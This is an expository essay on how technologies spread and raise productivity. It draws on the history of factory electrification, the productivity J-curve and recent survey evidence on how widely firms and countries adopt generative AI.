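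If Comin is right, poorer countries will rarely be able to skip a stage. Fink and colleagues are more hopeful, because their data show a narrowing gap in use for technologies introduced after 1990. But the only such technologies in the data are the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and their use is measured by how many people live within reach of a signal. A farmer who lives beside a 4G mast and owns no phone counts as much as someone who runs a business on a phone. On this measure, developing economies reach 135% of the advanced level for 4G, which mostly shows that coverage is a poor measure of use. WIPO also advises caution, since the newer technologies may simply be cheaper and easier to scale.

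### How much of the delay was avoidable?

The most serious objection to the cost calculation is that Comin and Mestieri take each country's adoption lag for each technology as given, whereas Comin and Hobijn had earlier linked it to the cost of adopting. The later model can estimate the effects of a delay, but not what a country would have gained by trying to shorten it.

A late adopter may have had good reasons to wait. Stokey (2018), in *Technology Diffusion*, observes that many new technologies save labour and require capital, so high-wage economies presumably adopt them sooner. A tractor that replaces ten labourers saves less money where wages are low, so a government in a low-wage country that hurried to bring in tractors might have spent more on them than it saved in wages. For such a country, only part of the 18% gap with the leader is a loss that better policy could have prevented.

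Poverty may cause low use of technology as well as result from it. Comin and Mestieri correct for income to try to account for this. When they let demand for technology rise faster than income, the simulated gap widens by a factor of 2.6, about two-thirds of the actual divergence, instead of 2.9.

The intensity of use has a different weakness because it is a residual. It includes everything that makes a country use a technology less than its income and starting date would predict, such as taxes, bad roads, scarce credit, or interest groups that block a rival. Comin and Mestieri say they don't try to explain why it diverged, and they call this probably the most significant question their findings raise. So when they attribute most of the income gap to technology diffusion, they identify where the gap shows up but not what causes it. A finance minister could not use their paper to decide whether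 to spend on training, roads or credit.

Gregory Clark's work on cotton mills around 1910, cited in Comin and Mestieri's 2014 chapter, is direct evidence that the same equipment can yield very different results. Mills in many countries ran spindles and looms, and how intensively they used them accounted for most of the difference in productivity between countries.

### When a technology arrives everywhere at once

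The telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, ChatGPT had users in almost every country within days of its launch. The American share of traffic to generative AI services fell from over 70% at launch to about 25% a month later.

If the adoption lag is close to zero everywhere, $a$ is the main term in the equation that can still differ between countries. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI use already ranges from over half of working-age people in Singapore to under a tenth in many poorer economies. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in companies, found that even firms with the same product differ substantially in how many of their workers use it, how much they use it and for which tasks.

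The lag hasn't quite disappeared, though. In Comin and Mestieri's model, $D$ is the age of the best version that a country uses in production, which is a stricter test than whether anyone there has tried the newest one. If a ministry's staff chat with this month's model but its claims system runs on one from two years ago, the ministry is two years behind by this measure. When a technology improves quickly, a two-year lag could mean missing large gains.

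Comin's explanation also implies that AI will be used most in offices that already use databases and ordinary software well, since those technologies came before it. An office with its records on paper would get little from AI, however early it bought a licence. WIPO suggests that AI might break the pattern because language models can help people find and apply know-how they lack. For example, a clerk can ask a chatbot how to clean up a spreadsheet, whereas earlier machines such as the loom could not give advice.

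## Why do productivity gains come years after a technology is adopted?

In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet total factor productivity had almost stopped growing. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) gives estimates of about 1.4% annual growth from 1890 to 1966 and 0.04% from 1966 to 1989.

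David, an economic historian, explained Solow's paradox by arguing that the gains from computers would come late, because firms have to change much else before a general-purpose technology raises productivity. Other economists blamed the statistics or thought that enthusiasts had oversold the computer. Computers supplied under 1% of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979 and about 14% in 1990, which David thought put the computer roughly where the electric motor had been in 1900. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) recounts that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1900, about twenty years after Edison's light bulb.

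### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Friction in the shafts used up between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

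American factories began driving machines with electric motors around 1883. At first, most owners who bought a motor put it where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Managers could then switch off idle departments, and coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a 25% cut in coal lowered that cost by less than 1%.

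The large gains came when factories put a separate motor on each machine and took the shafts down. This required five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the same machines in a group. But factories could now arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth across the building. Cranes could use the space that the belts had filled, and roofs could be lighter because they no longer carried heavy shafts. In 1901 an engineering professor summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Owners with good results were probably more likely to report to engineering societies, but the gains were far larger than any possible saving on coal.

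The table combines electricity's share of the power that drove factory machinery with Devine's indexes of manufacturing productivity. The shares come from David, from Devine, and from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
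| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | about 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

For the first forty years, factories got less and less output from each unit of capital, and for about three decades total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year. Both measures then jumped between 1919 and 1929, when total factor productivity grew by more than 5% a year.

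Factories were slow to switch from steam to electricity mainly because most owners had steam-powered plants that still worked, and replacing them early would have cost more than the motors saved. Power from central stations became much cheaper only after about 1914, and good investment conditions in the 1920s led firms to build new plants designed for electricity. Architects and engineers also had to work out the new layouts for each industry.

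The arithmetic of diffusion also contributed to the delay. David showed that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth after it has passed 50% of its potential use. Suppose it cuts costs by a share $s$ wherever firms use it, and a share $D$ of production uses it. Average cost is then $1 - sD$, and it falls at a proportional rate of $sD'/(1 - sD)$, where $D'$ is the speed of diffusion. On a standard S-shaped curve, $D'$ peaks at 50% diffusion, but the denominator keeps shrinking, so productivity grows fastest a little later.

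Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and Congress restricted it in 1921 and 1924. Relative to other prices, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer, which suited electrified plants because an unreliable worker could disrupt the whole line. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a general cause, but either electricity or higher wages could be that cause.

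David warned against using the history of the electric motor to predict when computers would raise productivity. He wrote that the similar percentages could be coincidence and that nothing guarantees gains will follow. He did see the same early pattern in offices. Personal computers made letters and slides look better, but firms mostly left the organisation of work alone, and learning and maintaining the machines could use up the time they saved. The benefits office that gave its caseworkers a chatbot and changed nothing else was in much the same position.

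### The productivity J-curve

David's account explains why real gains arrive late. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that productivity statistics also understate gains in the early years and overstate them later.

A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to train people, redesign processes and clean up its data. These complementary investments create a lasting asset, much as building a warehouse does, but accountants and national statisticians mostly record the wages involved only as a cost. In the early years, the firm therefore seems to produce less with the same inputs. Later, the new processes help it produce more, and because nobody counted them as capital, the whole increase looks like productivity. Measured productivity dips and then rises above its old level, roughly in the shape of a letter J.

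A hypothetical insurer spends 100 a year on staff, buildings and computers and settles claims worth 100. For two years, it diverts 10 of the 100 each year into redesigning its work around AI. The new process starts in year 3 and raises output to 106. The redesign costs 20 in total, and a fair return on that capital is 10%, or 2 a year. From year 7, the insurer also spends 2 a year to keep the process up to date.

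| Year | Inputs spent on redesign | Claims settled | Measured productivity | Productivity with the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1–2 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | (90 + 10) / 100 = 1.00 |
| 3–6 | 0 | 106 | 1.06 | 106 / (100 + 2) = 1.04 |
| 7 onwards | 2 | 104 | 1.04 | (104 + 2) / (100 + 2) = 1.04 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, then rises by 18% in year 3, while true productivity rises once, by about 4%. From year 7 the two measures agree because the insurer adds about as much hidden capital each year as it uses. The insurer's customers do get less in the first two years, and anyone who judged the project at the end of year 2 would have cancelled it. The insurer makes up the lost output only in year 6.

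Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate hidden capital across the economy. If investors value a firm at much more than its recorded assets, the researchers treat part of the difference as training, processes and other assets missing from the balance sheet. In their 2021 paper, they calculate that counting the hidden capital tied to computers and software raises American total factor productivity to 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017, compared with 11.3% at the end of 2004. If so, official figures understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period, decades after firms began buying computers. They found that the effects of AI were still small but growing.

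A share price also rises when a firm gains monopoly power or investors become too optimistic, so researchers using this method could mistake either for hidden capital. A deeper problem is that almost any disappointing productivity figure is compatible with being on the early part of a J-curve, even if the technology will never raise productivity. The idea becomes testable only when researchers can observe the investment directly or follow early adopters long enough to see whether their productivity recovers.

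### Tests on AI

The best test so far comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses large surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, done with the US Census Bureau. Plants that used AI in production lost productivity and profit in the short run. They also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which are signs that they were rebuilding their production lines. The paper concludes that the dip is a real effect of adjustment and not only a fault in measurement. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play", especially for established firms.

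The early adopters later grew faster on average, but only if they got through the initial losses. If some plants closed or gave up along the way, the growth of the rest overstates what a manager should expect on the day of adoption. McElheran and colleagues present the early losses as an effect of AI, not just a correlation. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with its finding that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, which makes it less likely that weak plants turned to AI in desperation. But the data end in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so they offer little evidence about language models in offices.

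Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, bring the evidence up to 2025 for the largest listed American companies. They had a language model score 510 companies from 1 (no mention of using AI) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business), based on every paragraph about AI in the annual reports the companies filed with the US financial regulator. The average scores for each industry agree fairly well with a Census Bureau survey of AI use (a correlation of 0.76).

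Companies that were exploring or piloting AI had profit margins 1 to 3 percentage points lower than companies with no AI, whose margins averaged about 12%. Companies with deeply embedded AI had margins about 6 points higher than those with no AI. Outside the technology sector, margins were 2 to 3 points lower for companies exploring or piloting AI and 12.6 points higher for those with deeply embedded AI, but very few companies were in the second group. Technology companies showed no clear drop in margins at the early stages. When Yu and colleagues compared companies only with others in the same sector and year, the lower margins of companies exploring or piloting AI were no longer statistically significant, but the higher margins of companies with deeply embedded AI still were.

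Yu and colleagues report no meaningful link between AI and revenue per employee, their measure of productivity. They estimate that revenue per employee was 3 to 5% lower at companies just starting to use AI than at companies without it, and no different at companies where AI was deeply embedded. These figures show the initial dip of a J-curve but not the later rise. Yu and colleagues suggest that companies may not yet have adjusted their staffing, or that speeding up one task may not help while another part of the business holds up the work.

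Yu and colleagues say that these are correlations, and there are reasons to be careful with the 6 points. Profitable companies can afford more AI. The scale is also partly circular, because its top score requires that AI be central to the company's "strategy and financial performance". A company that embedded AI deeply but lost money on it might describe it more modestly to shareholders and score a 3.

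Some of the top scorers also sell AI, or equipment for it. Amphenol, which makes data centre connectors among many other products, rose from a score of 1 in 2023 to 5 in 2025, while AI companies were buying enormous amounts of hardware. Its profits may reflect other companies' use of AI more than its own. Non-technology companies with deeply embedded AI had about 20% more employees than they otherwise would have, with the same revenue per employee. They were growing quickly, and a growing company may have both more profit and more money to spend on AI.

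### Decades or years?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use David's history to argue that the large economic effects of AI will take decades. They see most of the obstacles in laws, habits and organisations. They also argue that in high-stakes work an organisation can learn whether a tool is safe only by using it carefully. One of their examples is an American tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospital use.

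The opposite view is that the main cause of the delay in electrification does not apply to AI. Factory owners waited because they would have had to scrap a working plant, whereas an office can use a rented model on the computers it already has. Yu and colleagues found no significant relationship between AI adoption and capital spending, apart from a few technology giants, because most companies buy AI as a service. Unlike electric motors, AI might also do some of its own installation, for instance by writing the code that connects a model to an old database or drafting the new procedures.

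Large companies have adopted AI quickly. The share of S&P 500 companies that use AI in production or have it deeply embedded rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025, while electric motors took ten years to go from 5% to 25% of factory power. One figure measures companies and the other horsepower, so the comparison shows only that AI started faster, not that the whole process will be shorter. Among businesses of all sizes, the Census Bureau's survey found that the share using AI to produce goods or services rose by 2.3 percentage points in the year to October 2024 and by 4 points in the following year, reaching 10%.

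Deep use of AI is concentrated in technology companies, which is evidence that AI spreads slowly. Two-thirds of the companies with deeply embedded AI in 2025 were technology companies, and none of the banks, insurers or utilities in the index had reached that level. The factories that McElheran and colleagues studied also needed new robots, so the claim that AI needs little equipment holds better for offices than for factories.

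Adoption may also be slow because firms have good reason to be cautious. Yu and colleagues cite a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which firms should adopt a risky technology gradually while they learn about it, then speed up once nothing has gone badly wrong. In that model, if a technology could do great damage, firms should adopt it more slowly the faster it improves.

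Economists had a similar dispute over computers. In 1998 Jack Triplett argued that the electric motor was a poor guide because computers were getting cheaper much faster than electricity had. David disputed the price figures, but his main reply was that the pace depends on how hard it is to change everything around the technology. The same reply applies to the argument from cheap equipment, because an office that saves on machinery still has to retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

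It works less well against the argument that AI can help with its own installation, which would make the surrounding changes easier. If that argument is right, companies that adopt AI in 2026 should have a shallower and shorter productivity dip than those that adopted it in 2018. Neither study can test this, because Yu and colleagues average over the whole decade from 2016 and the factory data stop in 2021.

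## How widely is AI used today, and how far apart are countries?

Three US surveys of workplace AI use in late 2025 produced estimates of 18%, 41% and 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the surveys, which differ in what they count, what they ask and who answers. The gap between their estimates is wider than the gap between most pairs of countries, so comparisons between countries don't mean much until we understand why the estimates differ.

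| Survey | Unit | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Firms, each counted equally | Someone at the business | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | The worker | Generative AI for one's job | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms, counted by number of employees | A senior executive | Any of seven kinds of AI, including robotics and autonomous vehicles | 78% |

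### Why the American figures disagree

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", a wording meant to leave out minor uses such as drafting emails. A little under 10% of firms said yes that September. The Bureau then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to about 18%. The rate in manufacturing more than doubled, presumably because a factory is more likely to use a chatbot in its sales office than on its production line. The jump came from the new wording, so the old and new figures aren't comparable.

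Rates of AI use also differ in how they are weighted. A firm-weighted rate counts a dentist with two assistants as much as a supermarket chain, while an employment-weighted rate weights each firm by its number of employees. Allen gives the American shares of firms and jobs by firm size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* gives rates of AI use for the two largest size classes in early 2026. The rates below for the two smaller classes are round numbers for illustration.

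| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 18% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% |

The two averages are:

$$\text{By firms: } 0.95(18) + 0.026(25) + 0.015(32) + 0.009(37) \approx 19\%$$

$$\text{By employment: } 0.266(18) + 0.076(25) + 0.097(32) + 0.562(37) \approx 31\%$$

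The largest firms contribute 21 of the 31 percentage points in the second average and a third of a point in the first. The 31% is the share of workers whose employer uses AI somewhere, not the share who use it themselves. If a bank with 10,000 staff uses AI only in a marketing team of fifty, all 10,000 are included in the 31%.

Allen thinks the surveys probably disagree mainly because they differ in sampling and unit of analysis. Census Bureau data suggest that weighting, at least, explains only a small part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed AI questions that the bureau added to its survey that winter, which about 117,000 businesses answered. It found that weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the Atlanta Fed's 78%.

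Some of those 46 points come from how the question is asked. The Atlanta Fed shows executives a list of technologies and asks which ones their firm uses, so a warehouse with a few robots counts as using AI. If only text generation with large language models counts, the rate falls from 78% to 54%.

The rest probably depends on who answers. About 10% of Census respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI, whereas a chief financial officer usually knows. But Allen points out that senior executives may also feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI. The samples also differ, since only about a tenth of the businesses in the Census sample answered the AI supplement, while the Atlanta Fed relies on about 1,000 executives who volunteered for a monthly panel. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which uses the Atlanta Fed's data, defends such panels by showing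 that their reports of sales and hiring have tracked official statistics for a decade. This is good evidence that the firms are typical in how fast they grow, though they could still be unusually keen on new technology.

The workers' answers are hard to square with the Census figures. In the supplement, 23% of firms, with 41% of employment, said their workers used AI in their tasks. This is more than the 18% that used AI in a business function, partly because staff can use a chatbot that their firm never adopted. But 41% of workers also told the Real-Time Population Survey that they personally use generative AI for their jobs. If both figures were right, practically everyone at those firms would have to use it. More likely, the people who fill in the Census form don't know everything their colleagues do, or some workers have a generous idea of what counts as using AI. (The population survey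 also covers public employees and the self-employed, which could account for a little of the difference.)

Allen recommends the Census rate for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, the population survey for the share of workers who use generative AI, and the Atlanta Fed's rate as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools at work. The Census rate had reached 19.8% by 3 May 2026, but since December it had grown only among firms with at least 20 employees.

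### How much do adopters use it?

Among firms that use AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asked about. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing and about half for finding information. Around two-thirds used it for three tasks or fewer.

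People don't spend much time using AI either. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions. In a typical week, 28% of the executives did not use AI at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours, and 7% for more than five hours. The average was about 1.5 hours. American employees reported 1.8 hours and British employees about two, which is at most about 5% of a 40-hour week. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 35% of American workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 12% had used it every day.

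An office where caseworkers use a chatbot to tidy their letters would therefore be fairly typical of adopters. Such limited use may help explain why about nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity so far.

### Three ways to compare countries

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, collects the same data on firms in every member state. In 2025, 20% of EU firms with at least ten workers used AI. The share ranged from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) uses these data to compare Germany, which ranked eighth at 26%, with the rest of the EU. In Germany, 23% of firms with 10 to 49 workers used AI, compared with 57% of those with 250 or more.

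Eurostat gives every firm equal weight, so a country with mostly small family businesses gets a low score even if its big employers use AI heavily. The figures also leave out banks and insurers, which are among the heaviest users elsewhere. They can't be compared with the Census Bureau's 18%, because more than half of American firms have fewer than five employees, and Eurostat excludes firms that small.

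The executive survey asked the same questions in each country. It found that 78% of firms use AI in the United States, 71% in the United Kingdom, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia, with an average of 69% across all responses. Yotzov and colleagues weighted the first three figures by employment but not the Australian one, which probably makes Australia look further behind than it is. Allen reports that the unweighted American figure is 69%, which reduces the gap between the United States and Australia from nineteen points to about ten.

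Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the source. At almost the same time, Eurostat reported that 26% of German firms used AI, while the figure in the executive survey was 65%. The ranking of countries can also change. American firms are ahead of German ones in the executive survey, but among firms with at least 250 employees, Eurostat reports that 57% use AI in Germany and the Census Bureau reports 37% in the United States. These last two figures don't show that large German firms are ahead, because Eurostat asks about a list of specific technologies and the Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks.

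Microsoft covers far more countries because it estimates use from anonymised data on how people use Windows computers, adjusted for other devices, internet access and population. It defines AI diffusion as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period for work, school or fun. *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) ranked the United Arab Emirates first in early 2026, at 70.1%, and the United States 21st, at 31.3%. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* ranked the United States 24th a few months earlier and concluded that leading in innovation does not by itself lead to broad use.

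Microsoft released figures for the second quarter of 2026 on 21 September, covering 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The last column of the table comes from two news reports on that release, one by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) and one from China, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North roughly means the richer countries.

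| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

Microsoft's figure for the United States looks low. In November 2025, about half of Americans said in the Real-Time Population Survey that they used generative AI outside work, nearly twice Microsoft's estimate for the same half-year. People may overstate their use in surveys, but Microsoft also can't directly observe AI use on iPhones and Macs, which are common in the United States. If its adjustments miss more use in some countries than in others, its country rankings will be wrong too.

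### China and public employees

China is the most important country that these data measure badly. Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). In Microsoft's first figures, for early 2025, 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States (Campus Technology, *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist*, 2026).

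Microsoft may also undercount Chinese users because of the products it tracks. A list of the sites and apps it counts includes DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen but not Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, made by TikTok's parent company ByteDance. The official China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population, more than twice Microsoft's rate. Its definition of a user may be too broad, and the Chinese government has reason to favor a high number because it wants to lead in AI. Chinese use is probably well above 15%, but these figures don't show whether it is above or below the American level.

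Data on public employees are thinner still, which is a problem for a claim that singles out governments. The Census Bureau surveys private employers, Eurostat surveys enterprises, and the executive panels consist of companies. Microsoft's index includes civil servants but doesn't separate them from everyone else. The benefits office in the earlier example would not appear in any of the firm surveys. The figures in this section therefore provide considerable evidence about the large firms in the argument but almost none about the governments.

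### A country's jobs predict much of its AI use

People use chatbots mostly for writing, finding information and working with documents, so a country of farmers has less use for them than a country of accountants. In July 2026, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, tested how far this explains the differences between countries. They took scores from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, for how much of the work in each occupation AI could speed up or take over. They then averaged the scores across each country's workers:

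$$n_i = \frac{\sum_j c_{ij} e_j}{\sum_j c_{ij}}$$

$e_j$ is the score for occupation $j$, $c_{ij}$ is the number of people in country $i$ in that occupation, and $n_i$ is the country's exposure to AI. Suppose, to simplify, that all office and knowledge work scores 0.45 and all other work scores 0.15. Office and knowledge work makes up 61% of employment in the United States and 14% in India, so the United States would score 0.33 and India 0.19. Murugan and colleagues used 40 groups of occupations in 141 countries. Their scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large financial sector.

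The score alone accounts for 61% of the variation between countries in Microsoft's index, 81% in OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT use per person, and 77% in the use of Anthropic's Claude. When one country scores 0.10 higher than another, its rate in Microsoft's index is about 20 percentage points higher on average. A country can therefore have low use without being slow to adopt AI. In Mozambique, 73% of workers are in agriculture and 5% do office or knowledge work, so the country would rank near the bottom even if every office there adopted AI.

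Those percentages make the explanation look stronger than it is. Once Murugan and colleagues accounted for national income and the share of white-collar workers, the exposure score added almost nothing to their predictions. Richer countries have more office workers, but they also have faster internet, more computers and more money for subscriptions, and the data can't easily separate these causes. The method also assumes that a software engineer's job is the same in Delhi as in San Francisco.

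Even within the United States, where workers mostly share the same language, chatbots and internet, AI use varies widely by industry. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 70% of people in the information industry used generative AI at work, against 21% in hotels and restaurants. Education and pay also differ between those industries, but the nature of the work surely explains much of the gap.

Job mix can't explain everything, though. Singapore scores 0.37 for exposure, and its rate in Microsoft's index is about 31 points above the American one. For jobs alone to explain that gap, the United States would need an exposure score of around 0.22, close to India's. Its true score must be far higher, because 61% of Americans are in office and knowledge work. Either Americans use AI less than their jobs would allow, or Microsoft undercounts them.

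The divide between urban and rural counties explains little of the low American ranking. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* attributes part of the ranking to this divide. But AI use averages 32.9% in metropolitan counties, less than two points above the national rate, so raising the whole country to that level would barely narrow the gap with Singapore.

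A fairer test of whether a country is slow to adopt AI would compare it with countries that have similar jobs and incomes. This comparison helps show how much the country loses by delaying. If a country uses little AI because most of its people farm, buying more chatbots won't raise its income much, whereas a country with a lot of underused office software could gain now by using it more.

### Are the gaps closing?

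The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is widening in percentage points. According to Microsoft, the Global North was 10.6 points ahead of the Global South in late 2025 and 12.6 points ahead by the second quarter of 2026. The relative gap barely changed, with people in the North 1.75 times as likely to use AI at the start of that period and 1.78 times as likely at the end.

The gap in percentage points can widen even if poorer countries aren't falling further behind. When a technology spreads along an S-shaped curve, a country following the same path a few years later will see the gap grow while the leader is on the steep part and shrink as the leader levels off. But if the South were already catching up, the ratio of Northern to Southern adoption should be falling, and it isn't. Three readings over less than a year are too few to tell which way the ratio will go.

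Europe looks slightly more encouraging. According to Eurostat, the share of firms using AI rose from 27.6% to 42% in Denmark between 2024 and 2025, and from 3.1% to 5.2% in Romania. The gap between them grew by half in percentage points, but Romania's share grew slightly faster in proportion. At those rates, Romania would take decades to catch up, unless Denmark's share levelled off first.

South Korea was 25th in Microsoft's AI adoption ranking in the first half of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 12th, with 40.6% of working-age people using AI, according to Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*. Microsoft points to government policy, models that work better in Korean, and features that appealed to consumers. A country's mix of jobs changes too little in a year to explain the rise. Within the United States, the gap between large and small firms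 widened in early 2026 because only firms with 20 or more employees increased their use.

As more people try AI, counting who uses it will become less informative. The share of British firms using it rose from 61% to 71% in 2025, and the leaders in every ranking will soon run out of people or firms to add, so gaps in adoption will eventually shrink. Gaps in how intensively countries use AI need not shrink, and Comin and Mestieri found that such gaps grew for earlier technologies. Murugan and colleagues' results suggest that for AI they are already much wider than the gaps in adoption. A country that scores 0.10 higher on exposure has about 20 points more adoption in Microsoft's index, but about twelve times as much Claude use per working-age person. This probably exaggerates the difference, because Claude is only one product and programmers favour it. Still, a country could reach Singapore's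 rate of adoption while doing only a small fraction of the work with AI that Singapore does.

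## What slows adoption in large firms?

Large firms buy AI earlier than small ones, but few have rebuilt their work around it. *Innovation without borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues) uses European Central Bank survey data on firms of all sizes in twelve EU countries. About 28% of firms had invested in AI by June 2025, but only 9% reported using it significantly. *Adopting and investing in AI* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same survey, found that young firms also adopt AI more often. A large, long-established firm can afford AI, but it has to fit AI around decades of software, rules and job descriptions.

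### What happens after a firm buys access

In August 2026, *How Organizations Use AI* described in detail the use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy and manage for their staff. Its researchers all work for OpenAI except two academics, whom OpenAI paid as contractors. They linked account records to job titles and to the finances of listed American companies, and used software to sort messages by task. Their job-title data cover about 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations, six months after each started using the product.

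Early buyers were much bigger than other listed companies. The table shows the median company in each group for 2024. Some of the non-buyers may use a rival's product.

| | Bought ChatGPT Enterprise | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Research spending | $113 million | $10 million |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |

Buyers had also spent more per employee on overheads such as management and marketing, a rough measure of how much a firm has invested in its own organisation. This fits the idea that complementary investment prepares a firm for AI. But the link halved in size and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out technology and research-heavy industries.

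Companies use the product more after they buy it. The amount of text it generated rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among companies that already had it in June 2025, the amount rose about fourfold, so they account for about half of the increase. Larger companies use it less per employee, which may be partly because they buy licences for a smaller share of their staff. A company with 50,000 staff and 2,000 licences will have a low average even if the licence holders use the product heavily.

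At the average company, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly users and early-career staff 7%. But early-career users sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in their firm, while executives, who have the authority to redesign processes, sent fewer.

More than half of weekly users wrote documentation or other technical text with AI, and nearly half used it for technical computer work. Many also drafted messages, looked up facts or asked about law and tax. Finance firms used it more for financial questions, but measured by number of messages, use was similar across industries. Staff seem to use it mostly for the writing that every office does, and less for work specific to their industry.

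The researchers conclude that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment", because firms still have to find good uses, train people and reorganise work. They did not measure output, and they found no reliable link between heavier use and earlier revenue per employee after adjusting for size and industry. They also could not see the tools that companies build by connecting a model to their own software, where the deepest use would show up.

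### Old software and scattered data

Many large firms still depend on legacy systems, old computer systems that are hard to update or connect. A chatbot needs only a browser, but to settle an insurance claim, AI has to read the customer's policy from one system and write a decision into another. If those systems can't exchange data with newer software, an employee has to copy text into the chatbot and type the answer back, so the firm saves only some drafting time.

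Scattered data also slow adoption. Sales, billing and complaints departments may each hold a different address for the same customer, and experienced staff know which one to trust. A model with access to all three departments' records may use the wrong address, and if it has only one department's records, it may miss a complaint. Someone has to decide which records the tool should rely on before it is useful.

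AI suppliers seem to agree that customers need more than access to AI. In June 2026 the technology news outlet The Information reported that suppliers were competing to send engineers into customers' offices to help them use it.

In KPMG's 2025 deployment, for example, the work lay in judging which of three million documents were worth giving to the assistant the firm had bought, according to Castellacci. The assistant then helped consultants move clients' business software to new systems, so AI was helping to remove the old software that slows its adoption.

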